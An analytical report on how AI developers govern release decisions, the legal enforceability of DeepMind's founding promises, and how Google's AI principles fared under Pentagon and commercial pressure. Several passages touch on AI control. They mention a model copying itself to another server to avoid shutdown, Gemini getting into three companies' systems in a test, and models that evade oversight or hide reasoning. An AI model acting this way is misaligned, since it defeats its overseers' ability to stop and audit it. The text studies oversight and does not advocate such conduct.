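DeepMind created one independent body that worked for a while. In February 2016 it launched DeepMind Health, which made Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient may have a kidney injury. It also appointed outsiders to examine the new business. The nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) included its chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

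The reviewers were unpaid and signed no nondisclosure agreements. They could hire outside experts they chose at DeepMind Health's expense, and DeepMind Health required only that they publish a report each year (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). For the first report, they commissioned a legal opinion on how DeepMind Health handled data. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that they had wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

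The second report covered DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet. Huppert warned in the foreword that a company so close to Google would have to be better than "good enough". The reviewers also wrote twelve principles, which included not seeking excessive profits from the public sector and encouraging competition. DeepMind Health agreed to let the reviewers judge it against these every year.

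*DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) welcomed the independent review panel's "robust challenges". Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced it was transferring DeepMind Health to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind justified this by saying the panel focused too much on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

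The panel may well have been too British for a global product. Google could have added members from other countries, but nobody could make it do so. The reviewers could investigate and publish, but they apparently had no power over a transfer that would abolish their panel. The UK's data protection regulator was in a stronger position. In 2017 it had found that a London hospital broke the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. When Google took over Streams, the regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

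### Who could have enforced the 2014 promise?

The answer depends on the contract, which neither DeepMind nor Google has published. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), published in *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843*, Hal Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. A source told him that it put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. If that is accurate, Google had promised much more than a discussion group. But the board would gain control only once the technology existed, and the parties could easily disagree about when that was.

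Only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it. Suppose English law applied and the parties were Google and DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind after the sale, so it could have made DeepMind release Google from the agreement. If the founders had signed personally, they could have sued, but they worked for Google and depended on it to fund their research. Tallinn and the other former shareholders could have sued if the promise was part of the agreement to sell their shares.

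A member of the public would have needed the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 to enforce a promise to protect humanity. The Act lets outsiders enforce a contract that gives them the right to do so or is meant to benefit them, provided the contract identifies them by name, class or description. A lawyer could argue that humanity is such a class. But commercial contracts usually exclude the Act, and a judge would be reluctant to conclude that Google had meant to let anyone in the world sue it. The founders could have avoided this problem by naming a charity or a university in the contract and giving it the right to enforce the promise.

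Damages would have been close to useless. They compensate for losses caused by a broken promise, and former shareholders who had already been paid would not have been any richer if the ethics board had met more often. Damages would not have been based on the higher offer they had turned down.

The better remedy would have been specific performance, a court order to carry out a promise. In Beswick v Beswick (1968), a man sold his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow a weekly sum after the man died. The nephew stopped paying. Damages would have been nominal because the man's estate had lost almost nothing, so the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ordered the nephew to pay the widow. DeepMind's former owners could have made a similar argument, since they too had sold a business partly in return for a promise that benefited other people.

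But English courts are reluctant to make orders that they would have to keep supervising. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making store open, even though the lease required it. A judge might order Google to appoint a board and call a meeting, but would be unlikely to supervise the quality of the discussion for twenty years. Google could also argue that the board had met, so it had kept its promise.

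A promise not to do something is easier to enforce. If Google had agreed not to use a defined type of model without the written consent of a named outsider, that person could have asked for an injunction as soon as Google prepared to use such a model. The judge would only have had to decide whether the model fitted the definition and whether the outsider had consented.

### What a company limited by guarantee would have changed

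A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed amount, often £1, if the company fails. The members vote on changes to the articles and can remove directors, much as shareholders do. Since there are no shares, nobody can buy control on a stock market or collect dividends. Alphabet would have needed another way to earn a return, such as a license to use DeepMind's research.

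A company's independence under this form depends on who its members are. If Alphabet were the only member, it could replace the whole board, including the three outsiders. The founders' plan for nine directors would have protected DeepMind only if Alphabet did not control the membership.

Suppose the founders, Alphabet and an independent trust were each a member with one vote. Removing a director takes more than half the votes, and changing the articles takes at least three quarters. Any two members could therefore remove a director, but two votes out of three is 67 percent, so each member could veto changes to the mission. Alphabet and the trust could still remove the founders' directors, unless the articles gave the founders extra votes on that question. English law has allowed such weighted votes since a 1970 case about a family company.

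DeepMind also couldn't simply have become a company limited by guarantee, because English law doesn't let a company with shares convert directly into one. Alphabet would have had to create a new company and transfer the business to it. However good its constitution, the new company would have had nothing to govern without the researchers, the rights to the code and a long-term contract for computing power.

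### What a sole owner can undo

The founders could have asked for protections that did not require a new type of company. One such protection, a mission clause in DeepMind's articles, would have done little because a sole owner can delete even an entrenched clause.

A veto share would have been much stronger. DeepMind would have issued one special share to an outsider, and its articles of association would have required the holder's consent for specified decisions, including any change to the veto itself. The British government kept such shares, known as golden shares, when it privatized companies such as Rolls-Royce. *The Economist* has a similar arrangement, in which independent trustees must approve the appointment of its editor. Pearson, a listed company, owned half of the magazine's parent for decades but could not control it.

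A veto share lets its holder block only the actions listed in the company's articles of association. A holder who could veto changes to DeepMind's mission could not have stopped Google from cutting DeepMind's budget, hiring its researchers or building the same model at Google Brain. To prevent that, the holder would have needed a promise from Google itself not to bypass DeepMind.

The third protection, an asset lock, stops a company from giving its assets to its owners. An ordinary company can put one in its articles, but a sole owner can remove it. The lock is permanent in a community interest company, a British form that Parliament created in 2004 for social enterprises. The founders gave their own plan a very similar name. A community interest company can become a charity or dissolve, but it can't become an ordinary company. A public regulator can also replace its directors.

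Even this lock would not have fully met the founders' aims, because it only prevents a company from transferring assets for less than they are worth. DeepMind could still have sold Google a dangerous model at full price.

| Device | Could Alphabet undo it as sole owner? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with DeepMind alone | Yes, by having DeepMind release it | Only DeepMind |
| Contract with a named outsider | No | The outsider |
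| Mission clause in the articles, even if entrenched | Yes | Only the company, in practice |
| Company limited by guarantee | Yes, if it is the only member | The members |
| Veto share held by an outsider | No (Alphabet would no longer be the sole shareholder) | The holder |
| Asset lock in ordinary articles | Yes | Only the company, in practice |
| Asset lock in a community interest company | No | The regulator |

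Outsiders with formal power must also be willing to use it, and a trustee chosen and paid by Google might never vote against Google. The founders would have needed rules for replacing trustees and enough money for the trust to hire its own lawyers and technical experts, as DeepMind Health's reviewers could.

### Could Alphabet's board have agreed?

Alphabet's directors could almost certainly have agreed to a version of Project Mario without breaching their duties. They could have said that DeepMind's researchers would leave otherwise, that governments and the public would trust an independent laboratory more, and that Alphabet would keep a license to the results. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court would have accepted any of these reasons if the directors honestly believed it.

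DeepMind lost about $600 million in 2019, less than 2 percent of Alphabet's profit that year, which was small enough to make those reasons credible. Alphabet could have given up control of a subsidiary that size without a shareholder vote, and if a vote had been required, Page and Brin could have decided the result.

Even an outright gift might have been lawful, because Delaware companies may donate money for charitable and scientific purposes. In Theodora Holding v. Henderson (1969), the Court of Chancery upheld a company's gift of $528,000 in stock to a charitable foundation because the amount was reasonable for the company. Alphabet's directors would have been in legal trouble only if the gift had been unreasonably large, or if they had traded DeepMind away on terms so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept them.

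The same deal would be much harder to justify now, because Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models on which much of Alphabet's business depends. If the directors gave those models to a company that Alphabet didn't control and got little in return, shareholders could plausibly claim that the directors had wasted Alphabet's assets. The directors could still give an outside trust a narrow veto, such as the power to block the release of a model that had failed a specified safety test. Alphabet would keep its ownership and revenue, and the board could defend the veto as a way to avoid a ruinous accident.

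## Who inside each company can stop a model from being released?

At Meta, the chief AI officer approves the release of frontier models and also runs the lab that builds them. Microsoft leaves the decision to executives in charge of AI governance, Google to a review forum inside Google DeepMind, and Amazon to its senior leaders. All of them can stop a release at their own company, but the chief executive they work under could overrule them. The four companies' published rules don't appear to require board approval.

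### From a test result to a decision

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, voluntarily promised to publish rules for managing severe risks. The resulting frontier safety frameworks share a basic sequence. Evaluators test how much a model could contribute to a disaster, the company adds safeguards if the result crosses a threshold, and someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

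Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes this sequence most clearly. Suppose Microsoft AI has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Microsoft first runs general benchmarks, such as tests of scientific reasoning, during and after training and again before release. It picks benchmarks where the best models typically score below 70 percent, because a test that every leading model passes can't reveal an unusually capable one. If the new model performs at the frontier, evaluators examine it more closely and try to get as much dangerous help from it as they can. They might fine-tune it or connect it to other tools, as a well-equipped attacker would.

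The model then gets one of four ratings. It is medium risk if it gives some help to a person with a relevant PhD who is developing a known weapon. It is high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general science education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one. It is critical risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

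Microsoft doesn't set a numerical threshold for meaningful uplift. Suppose science graduates with the model complete 30 percent of a harmless practice exercise, and graduates with only a search engine complete 20 percent. Evaluators could disagree about whether that ten-point difference is meaningful. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of testing is still developing.

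Evaluators may also consider what people can already do with openly available models. If one of those models gets the graduates to 28 percent, the new model adds only two percentage points. Its rating might then fall from high to medium, although its capabilities haven't changed.

When a model receives a high rating, Microsoft restricts access to its weights, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and monitors how people use it. Evaluators then test the model again, and its rating has to come down to low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't achieve that.

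Finally, a recommendation goes to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. It must make the case that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards make a secure release possible. The executives decide, and they must also be satisfied that staff tested the model in good faith. An evaluator who rates a model as high risk can oblige Microsoft, under its own rules, to hold it back, but cannot enforce those rules if the executives approve the model anyway.

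Microsoft has no such thresholds yet for models that escape human control. It added loss of control to its list of tracked risks in February 2026 and is still working out how to test for it.

### Who gives the approval?

Microsoft doesn't name the executive officers who decide whether to release a model. Its chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, and Natasha Crampton signs the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) with that title. She may also help decide on releases, but the framework doesn't explicitly give her that power. Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a catalog of AI policy documents. The 2026 framework doesn't mention that board.

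Google is less specific about who can stop a release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a dangerous capability level needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the safety case before the model is released. This is presumably the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies as approving model releases. Google doesn't list the forum's members or explain what happens if they disagree.

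The February 2025 version of Google's framework named three councils that might approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level. Two were at Google DeepMind, one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety, and the third was a Google compliance council. The current version names none of them. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin".

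Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and some of Alphabet's directors. It advises the board and management on long-term matters, such as technical safety and international standards. Directors who sit on it could learn a lot about Google's models, but the council only makes recommendations.

Meta identifies the decision-makers most clearly. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026 to replace an earlier framework, gives the main responsibility to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and the director of alignment and risk. Together they decide how dangerous a model is without safeguards. One passage allows either of them to approve its release, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Since the director works under Wang, the second passage is probably the better guide to what would happen if they disagreed. The director could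 ask for more tests or safeguards, but Wang could overrule the request.

Wang therefore has strong reasons to release a model and the power to decide whether it is safe enough. His staff also write the assessments. The preparedness and alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs is one of two teams credited with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which found that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels". The finding may still be right, but anyone on that team who rejected the model would have disappointed their own boss.

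Meta is also preparing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially. The reports will go to an internal governance team, the director and the chief AI officer, so Wang would be among those receiving a complaint that he had ignored a danger.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "critical capability thresholds" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Under the February 2025 version, the evaluation team reports any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders review the safeguards and make a "go/no-go" decision. That decision is Amazon's last chance to stop an open model like Ergo, because the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

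| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | Internal evaluators, with outside experts as needed | Teams under the director of alignment and risk, with outside experts where appropriate | Internal evaluators, sometimes with qualified outsiders | An internal evaluation team |
| Who decides? | An unnamed "governance function", presumably the Launch Review forum | The chief AI officer, or in one passage the director of alignment and risk | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leaders |
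| Does anyone else have a veto? | None stated | Possibly the company-wide risk review that every launch must go through | None stated | None stated |
| Is the parent's board told? | No stated rule for individual releases; some directors sit on the AGI Futures Council | The board oversees compliance in general | The board oversees the framework in general | No stated rule |
| Who may amend the rules? | Google, after internal bodies review the changes | Meta; the director handles updates under the chief AI officer | Microsoft, after the chief responsible AI officer reviews the changes | Amazon |

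All of these answers come from the companies' own documents. Outsiders have verified much less, and they have mostly examined the models, not the release decisions. For Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Those testers could warn Google about the model's capabilities but had no vote on its release, and testing a model can't show who approved the release or whether anyone objected.

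The chief executives can stop a release or push for its approval without a formal role in these frameworks, because the people who decide work for them. Meta and Microsoft promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns, but neither promises that an executive who refuses to approve a model will keep the power to decide. By contrast, the FTC's 2019 order gives members of Meta's privacy committee some protection from removal.

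### What a release decision misses

Approval for release often comes late. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for models it releases outside the company, so staff can keep training and using a model that isn't yet safe enough for the public. Models that can speed up AI research or evade oversight also need approval before staff use them for risky internal work, such as building Google's security systems, but not before staff train them further.

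Meta's and Microsoft's written policies go further by also restricting development. Meta says it will continue developing a model in its most dangerous category only if the risk is acceptable, and Microsoft's promise to pause covers development as well as release. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, so a veto over its release would probably have come too late to prevent that.

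Google also lets its reviewers consider what competitors have released. If an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company considering one model, but if every company follows it, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for the rest.

A company that finds a rule inconvenient can also change it. Microsoft promises to publish important changes within 30 days of adopting them. It could in principle weaken a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. (AI statutes now put some limits on such changes.)

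### Rules for a model and rules for people

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited six weeks of public comment. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list its four constraints. A model must never:

- resist correction or shutdown
- expand the scope of its work without authorization
- adopt goals that nobody gave it
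- hide its reasoning from human auditors

The comment period ran until late October, so the draft's wording may not be final. Meta has similarly promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down, and to test whether they do.

A code like this gives engineers a target for training and testing. If a model copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown, it has broken the first constraint, and the engineers have a technical problem to fix. A release rule governs people's authority to release a model. If Wang approves a model that failed its tests, the model may have behaved as designed, and retraining it won't solve the problem.

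Under the second constraint, a perfectly obedient model won't attack a power grid without authorization, but it might if an executive authorized the attack. A model that never resists shutdown is safer only if someone is willing to shut it down, and an executive might hesitate if thousands of customers depended on it. Making all of a model's reasoning visible to auditors has no effect if the company hasn't assigned anyone to read it.

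Companies need rules for the people who run them as well as rules for their models, since an executive's order to stop a model is useless if the model can evade it. But a code for models is easier to publish because it doesn't take power away from anyone who runs the company.

### A named person and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while stopping it still helps. Those people must also answer for failing to use that power. Being able to warn or publish a report doesn't count as control under this definition.

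Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI developer to name the person who can stop a system, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The developer should also show that someone has used this power or tested it with an independent observer present. If neither has happened, it should admit that. They would prefer the admission to a description of a process, because the power to stop a system is unproven until someone has tried it.

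None of the four frameworks passes this test. Google's refers to an "appropriate governance function" rather than a named person. Meta's comes closest because the company's chief AI officer is publicly known, but the framework doesn't include a record of releases that he delayed or refused.

A company could use a drill to test whether it can stop a release. Shortly before a launch, it might tell the release team that the model had failed a weapons test, and let an outsider watch whether the launch halted. This would expose practical faults, such as a team that never got the message. It would show less about whether an executive would delay a model for six months at a cost of $5 billion.

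Naming one person can also make that person too cautious, because someone who expects blame for every bad outcome may refuse anything risky. A surgeon can similarly keep her death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. They would also keep the names of staff who objected out of the public record, so that junior employees could object safely.

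The paper's evidence is mostly analogy. It compares AI developers with banks, airlines, rocket launches and Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the line, and accepts that none of the theories it draws on proves its proposals would work. The bank example also shows the limits of formal power, since Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the collapse in 2023.

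Publishing the name of the person who can stop a release would not make that person independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat it as a first step that a company can take alone. Later, they want an outside supervisor that the company can't dismiss to have its own power to stop a release, first under a contract and eventually under a law.

### Auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argues that these companies should have a team that reports directly to the board and examines whether their risk management works. Its members would be employees, but independent of senior management.

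Schuett uses a framework common in banking that divides responsibility for managing risk among three "lines". At an AI developer, the engineers who build a model would be the first line, responsible for its risks. Safety and compliance staff, the second line, would help the engineers and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, would check whether the other two were doing their jobs. They might find, for example, that evaluators had only two days to test a model, or that engineers had changed it after the tests.

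At all four companies, the board may hear about a model mainly from people who want to release it. Internal audit would address this weakness. An auditor could tell the directors if Wang had overruled a request for more tests, and employees could raise concerns with the auditors without going through the executive they were complaining about. A written warning would also make it much harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't known, which matters for their oversight duty.

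Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those links don't prove that internal audit caused the improvement, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He found no earlier study of how internal audit would work at a frontier AI developer.

He concedes that audits slow companies down and that senior managers can capture auditors, for example by influencing their pay or careers. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practice. That may be the hardest condition to meet in AI, because few people know how to judge a test for biological weapons risk and AI labs compete to hire them.

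Microsoft has adopted part of this idea by making its framework subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Meta says it uses a "lines of defense" model, and an internal governance team periodically reviews its risk management, but the framework doesn't specify whether that team reports to the board. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem, but doesn't mention internal audit.

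Even a very good auditor could not stop a release, but she could tell the directors that executives were about to break the company's own rules. The directors could then order the executives to wait. At Meta, directors who overruled Wang would still need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats.

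## Have internal principles held under commercial and political pressure?

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Outsiders could not easily have challenged either step in court, because the promises were company policy. Other limits have held, including one that led Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. In those cases the company still had the right to refuse and could do so without losing much.

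### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware, and about a dozen resigned. Google, which had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, let it lapse. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program.

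Pichai published Google's AI Principles in June 2018. They included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

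Four months later Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, and Amazon was the favorite to win. The principles may have influenced the decision, but they probably cost Google much less than $10 billion, since it might not have won anyway.

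### The 2019 advisory council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

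This time the pressure came from staff, and it ended the outside council Google had created to oversee its principles. The loss was modest because the council could only give advice. Its members had no legal right to stay, so they could not have challenged its closure in court. Google has not created another.

### Deleting the pledges

The principles at least gave employees a written rule to cite. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they said violated the company's own AI rules. Google's cloud business was selling AI developed at DeepMind to several governments and militaries.

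On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new principles that omitted the list of forbidden applications. Google now promised human oversight, respect for international law and human rights, and benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

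Google's 2018 principles ruled out certain weapons and surveillance regardless of the benefits, and the new ones don't. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. The 2018 principles did include such a test, but without the outright bans, Google can approve projects that the old principles would have forbidden, especially if the people applying the test want the contract.

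Deleting the pledge was also legally safer than breaking it. If Google had secretly built weapons while promising not to, investors or the FTC might have accused it of deception. Google avoided most of that risk by changing its policy openly. DeepMind's 2014 sale reportedly came with a separate promise about military use, but normally only the parties to that agreement could have enforced it.

Meta loosened a similar rule in November 2024. Its license for Llama had banned military uses, but Meta made an exception for American government agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama despite the ban. Because the license is a contract, Meta could in principle sue anyone who broke it, but it could also waive the ban for anyone it chose.

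### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

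Google accepted them too, by amending an existing $200 million contract, as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports. Press accounts of the agreement describe four important terms:

1. The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.
2. Both sides agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".
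3. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
4. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

Suppose the military wants Gemini to pick targets from drone footage, and the model refuses. The government can ask Google to change the filter. Google might object that the second term rules out this use, but the Pentagon could reply that an officer approves each list of targets and that this is appropriate oversight. It could also argue that "should not" only expresses a hope and doesn't forbid the use. If the use is lawful, the third term prevents Google from vetoing it.

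Legal experts read the contract in much the same way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that Google would have to remove safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it. The law permits a lot of surveillance, since agencies can buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI.

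Google called the deal "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The company said it was providing access to commercial models on standard industry terms, and that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could also point to Anthropic's treatment as evidence that refusing was damaging, and to Maven as evidence that another supplier would have taken the work.

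The agreement did not clearly break any promise Google still made in 2026. Even the 2018 list might not have prohibited it, because Gemini's main purpose isn't to injure people. But Google could hardly have honored that list on a classified network where it can't see what the military does with the model.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the agreement and described the attempt in a July 2026 blog post. He warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. Other parts are easier to check. For example, the *New York Times* reported on his petition at the time, and he has published a general version of his contract proposal.

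Turner reasoned that Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers who threatened to quit, but not a few people it couldn't replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In February Turner organized a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic at Turner's request.

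Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal with two rules for government customers. A person would have to control each use of force, and the government could not use Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people it wasn't already investigating. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts and could delay one by at most ten days. Google could overrule the body but would have to report this to its AI employees once a year. Even this plan gave nobody a veto, and it relied on the embarrassment of those reports to restrain Google.

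According to Turner, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but they never gave him an assessment. He also says senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign. More than 600 employees wrote to Pichai in April asking him to refuse classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google confirmed the deal the next day, The Next Web reports.

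Turner resigned in June. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google responded that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts" and protects employees who raise concerns from retaliation. Google did not explain in that response what happened to Turner's proposal.

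Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean could have threatened to privately, without success. If he made no threat, Turner's theory about irreplaceable people remains untested.

The campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. The *New York Times* reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and its researchers had backed Anthropic in court.

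### Why employees have less influence than in 2018

A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs have also made staff more cautious. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

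In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognize them as unions for DeepMind's London staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In a ballot of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 percent of those voting had backed the request. The organizers want Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse work on moral grounds.

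LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public body that helps resolve employment disputes. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, says a vote covering about 1,200 people was still pending on December 1. The union wins if more people vote for recognition than against it.

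Winning would not give the unions a say over which customers Google serves. Their request covers pay, hours and holiday, the same subjects British law lets a union insist on bargaining over. Google could choose to negotiate about which projects people work on, since a collective agreement can cover the "allocation of work or duties", according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026). But a union usually can't enforce such an agreement in court unless the agreement is in writing and expressly says it is legally binding.

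An individual right to refuse military work would be stronger if it became part of each researcher's employment contract, because the researcher could then sue over it. The union could also call a strike, even if the employer doesn't recognise it. British law protects strikes over working conditions and the allocation of work, but not purely political ones. A strike over whether researchers must work on weapons would therefore be more likely to be protected than one demanding that Google cancel the Pentagon contract.

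The researchers' main advantage is that Google would struggle to replace them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. She also reports that, after Liguori publicised a contract clause banning negative comments about DeepMind for life, the company was considering changes to it. In November a different union, Prospect, won the right to meet about 7,000 of Google's British staff outside DeepMind (UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*), but this does not amount to union recognition.

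### When companies did say no

In February 2026, two months before it signed the Pentagon agreement, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Google's internal review can evidently stop some weapons work, although recognizing a drone swarm as a weapon is much easier than predicting every use of a general-purpose model.

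Microsoft's case was more public. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft then disabled some of the storage and AI services the Israeli defense ministry had been using.

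The immediate trigger was the *Guardian*'s reporting, which Smith credited. Employees had protested against Microsoft's work for Israel for more than a year, and an earlier review, announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used the company's technology to harm people. The protests may still have made Microsoft take the report more seriously.

Microsoft could act because its contract let it cut off a customer who broke the terms. Google's Pentagon agreement gives it no such power over lawful operational decisions. The people whose calls Israel recorded had no power to cut off the service themselves. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit it had cut off planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

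### Safety teams and a late report

Commercial pressure also affects the staff who are supposed to apply a company's principles. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The newsletter *Platformer* reported that an executive had told the team that pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, but the team it eliminated had helped product designers apply those rules.

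Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development. Safety staff may notice problems sooner when they work alongside product engineers, but they then answer to managers who want to ship the product. Meta had not promised to keep the team, so the employees could do little except object or leave.

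In 2023 Google and other companies made a more specific promise, telling the White House they would publish safety reports for significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish the model card, which summarizes the model's capabilities and safety tests, until April 16. Critics found the card lacking in detail, and Google published a fuller version later that month.

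Google said that the March release was "experimental", that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. General availability came in June, so by Google's standard the card was early. But anyone with a free Google account could use the model within days of the March release. A promise to report on public releases means little if a company can avoid it by calling a release experimental.

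In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. The commitments were voluntary, so the lawmakers could not enforce them. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch that November, possibly because of the criticism.
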